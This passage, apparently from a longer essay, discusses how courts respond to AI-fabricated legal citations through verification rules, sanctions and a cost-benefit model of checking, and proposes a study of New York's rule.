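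The California Court of Appeal addressed this gap by requiring both courts and parties to verify the citations in all orders. It also recommended that the state's judicial authorities consider rules on checking citations, particularly in orders that parties draft. In *Don't sign blind*, an article about the decision, supervising judge Barmann (2026) argues that judges and lawyers now share responsibility for verifying that the law they rely on is real. Eleven days after the *Shahid* decision, a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, issued a standing order on AI. The order expressly covers proposed orders as well as briefs, according to a list compiled by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

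Only one duty in the table, the English instruction to read the underlying documents, would lead a clerk to discover an omission such as that of the service log in the freezer dispute.

### Careful review without evidence that it works

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, extends his objection about signatures to the rules as a whole. Nobody has measured how well careful review catches errors in legal documents. To decide how much checking a tool needs, a lawyer must know how often it fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reader is to notice them. He finds that existing studies measure failure rates for a few tools but hardly measure the other two.

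In his account, legal institutions have filled this gap with policies, required training, small pilots and advice to consult specialists. The record of each step, like a signature, shows only that the step took place. A 2024 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association allows lawyers to verify less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But the New York State Bar Association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, so lawyers must either check everything or guess how far to trust the tool.

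Williams mentions *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute in which an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. The judge improvised a test during the case by asking Copilot a similar question on three court computers, and got three slightly different answers. That was a sensible reason to distrust the calculation, but three answers to one question can't establish how reliable Copilot is in general.

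The legal system has done better with an older technology, software that sorts documents in large cases by whether they are relevant to the other side's requests. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade. The set of documents is fixed, so lawyers can label a random sample by hand and measure what share of the relevant documents the software found. An AI-drafted brief has no fixed set of correct answers to sample from, and a single invented case may matter more than a small percentage of missed documents.

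His objection is strongest for omissions and for arguments that stretch a real case. It is weaker for invented cases, and he accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools. A court doesn't need an error rate to require lawyers to look up each case, because the lookup normally gives a clear answer. In *Torres Campos*, *Shahid* and *Lacey*, the problem was that people who should have checked didn't.

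### Whether sanctions change what lawyers do

Courts that impose sanctions reason that lawyers who expect to be punished for false citations have a reason to prevent them. This argument doesn't depend on measuring the tools. Wilner reasoned this way in *Lacey*. One of the lawyers told Wilner that being exposed was enough to stop him and his colleagues from doing it again. Wilner agreed, but said he also had to deter other lawyers. He refused to consider the plaintiff's briefs, denied her the documents she had asked for, and ordered the two firms to pay a total of $31,100.

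The argument is plausible, and the threat of punishment can reduce errors even if nobody knows the error rate, but there is little direct evidence that it has. Charlotin's growing count doesn't show that sanctions have failed, because more lawyers are using AI. Individual cases aren't reassuring, though, since Bonar defended *Twigg* after her opponent had exposed it, and Lynch filed more false citations after Shahid had challenged the first two.

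A rough calculation shows what sanctions might achieve. Suppose that checking a brief costs C, that an unchecked brief contains a false citation with probability p, that someone catches it with probability d, and that being caught costs the lawyer F. A lawyer who thinks only about money will skip the check if

pdF < C

Reading all 60 authorities in a brief might cost $3,000, as it would for the bakery's lawyer. If p and d are both 50%, a $5,000 penalty has an expected cost of $1,250, too little to justify the reading. The penalty would have to exceed $12,000. But if looking up only the case names costs $300, the $5,000 penalty is more than enough to justify the lookup.

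If these figures are roughly right, sanctions should persuade more lawyers to confirm that their cases exist than to read them. Misdescribed cases are also less likely to be caught than invented ones, and some judges have punished lawyers only for the invented ones. Clerks might therefore see fewer cases like *Fenn* and a larger share of unsupported citations like the one to *Brandt*. The calculation leaves out professional pride, damage to a lawyer's reputation and the risk of losing the motion, all of which give lawyers more reason to check. Penalties can also be much larger. An article carried by ArcaMax describes a case in which a judge named Clarke imposed the largest penalty in Charlotin's database and concluded that the misconduct justified ending the plaintiff's case. He also called it "a notorious outlier".

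Researchers could use New York's rule to test whether a formal duty changes anything. Each judge can decide whether to adopt the model rule, so researchers could take random samples of briefs submitted to judges who did and judges who didn't, both before and after June 2026, and check every citation. The earlier briefs are needed for comparison because judges who adopt the rule may differ from the others in ways that also affect how lawyers behave. If false citations fell more in the courtrooms with the rule, that would support the case for accountability. Counting invented and unsupported citations separately would show whether lawyers had started to read their authorities or only to confirm that they exist.
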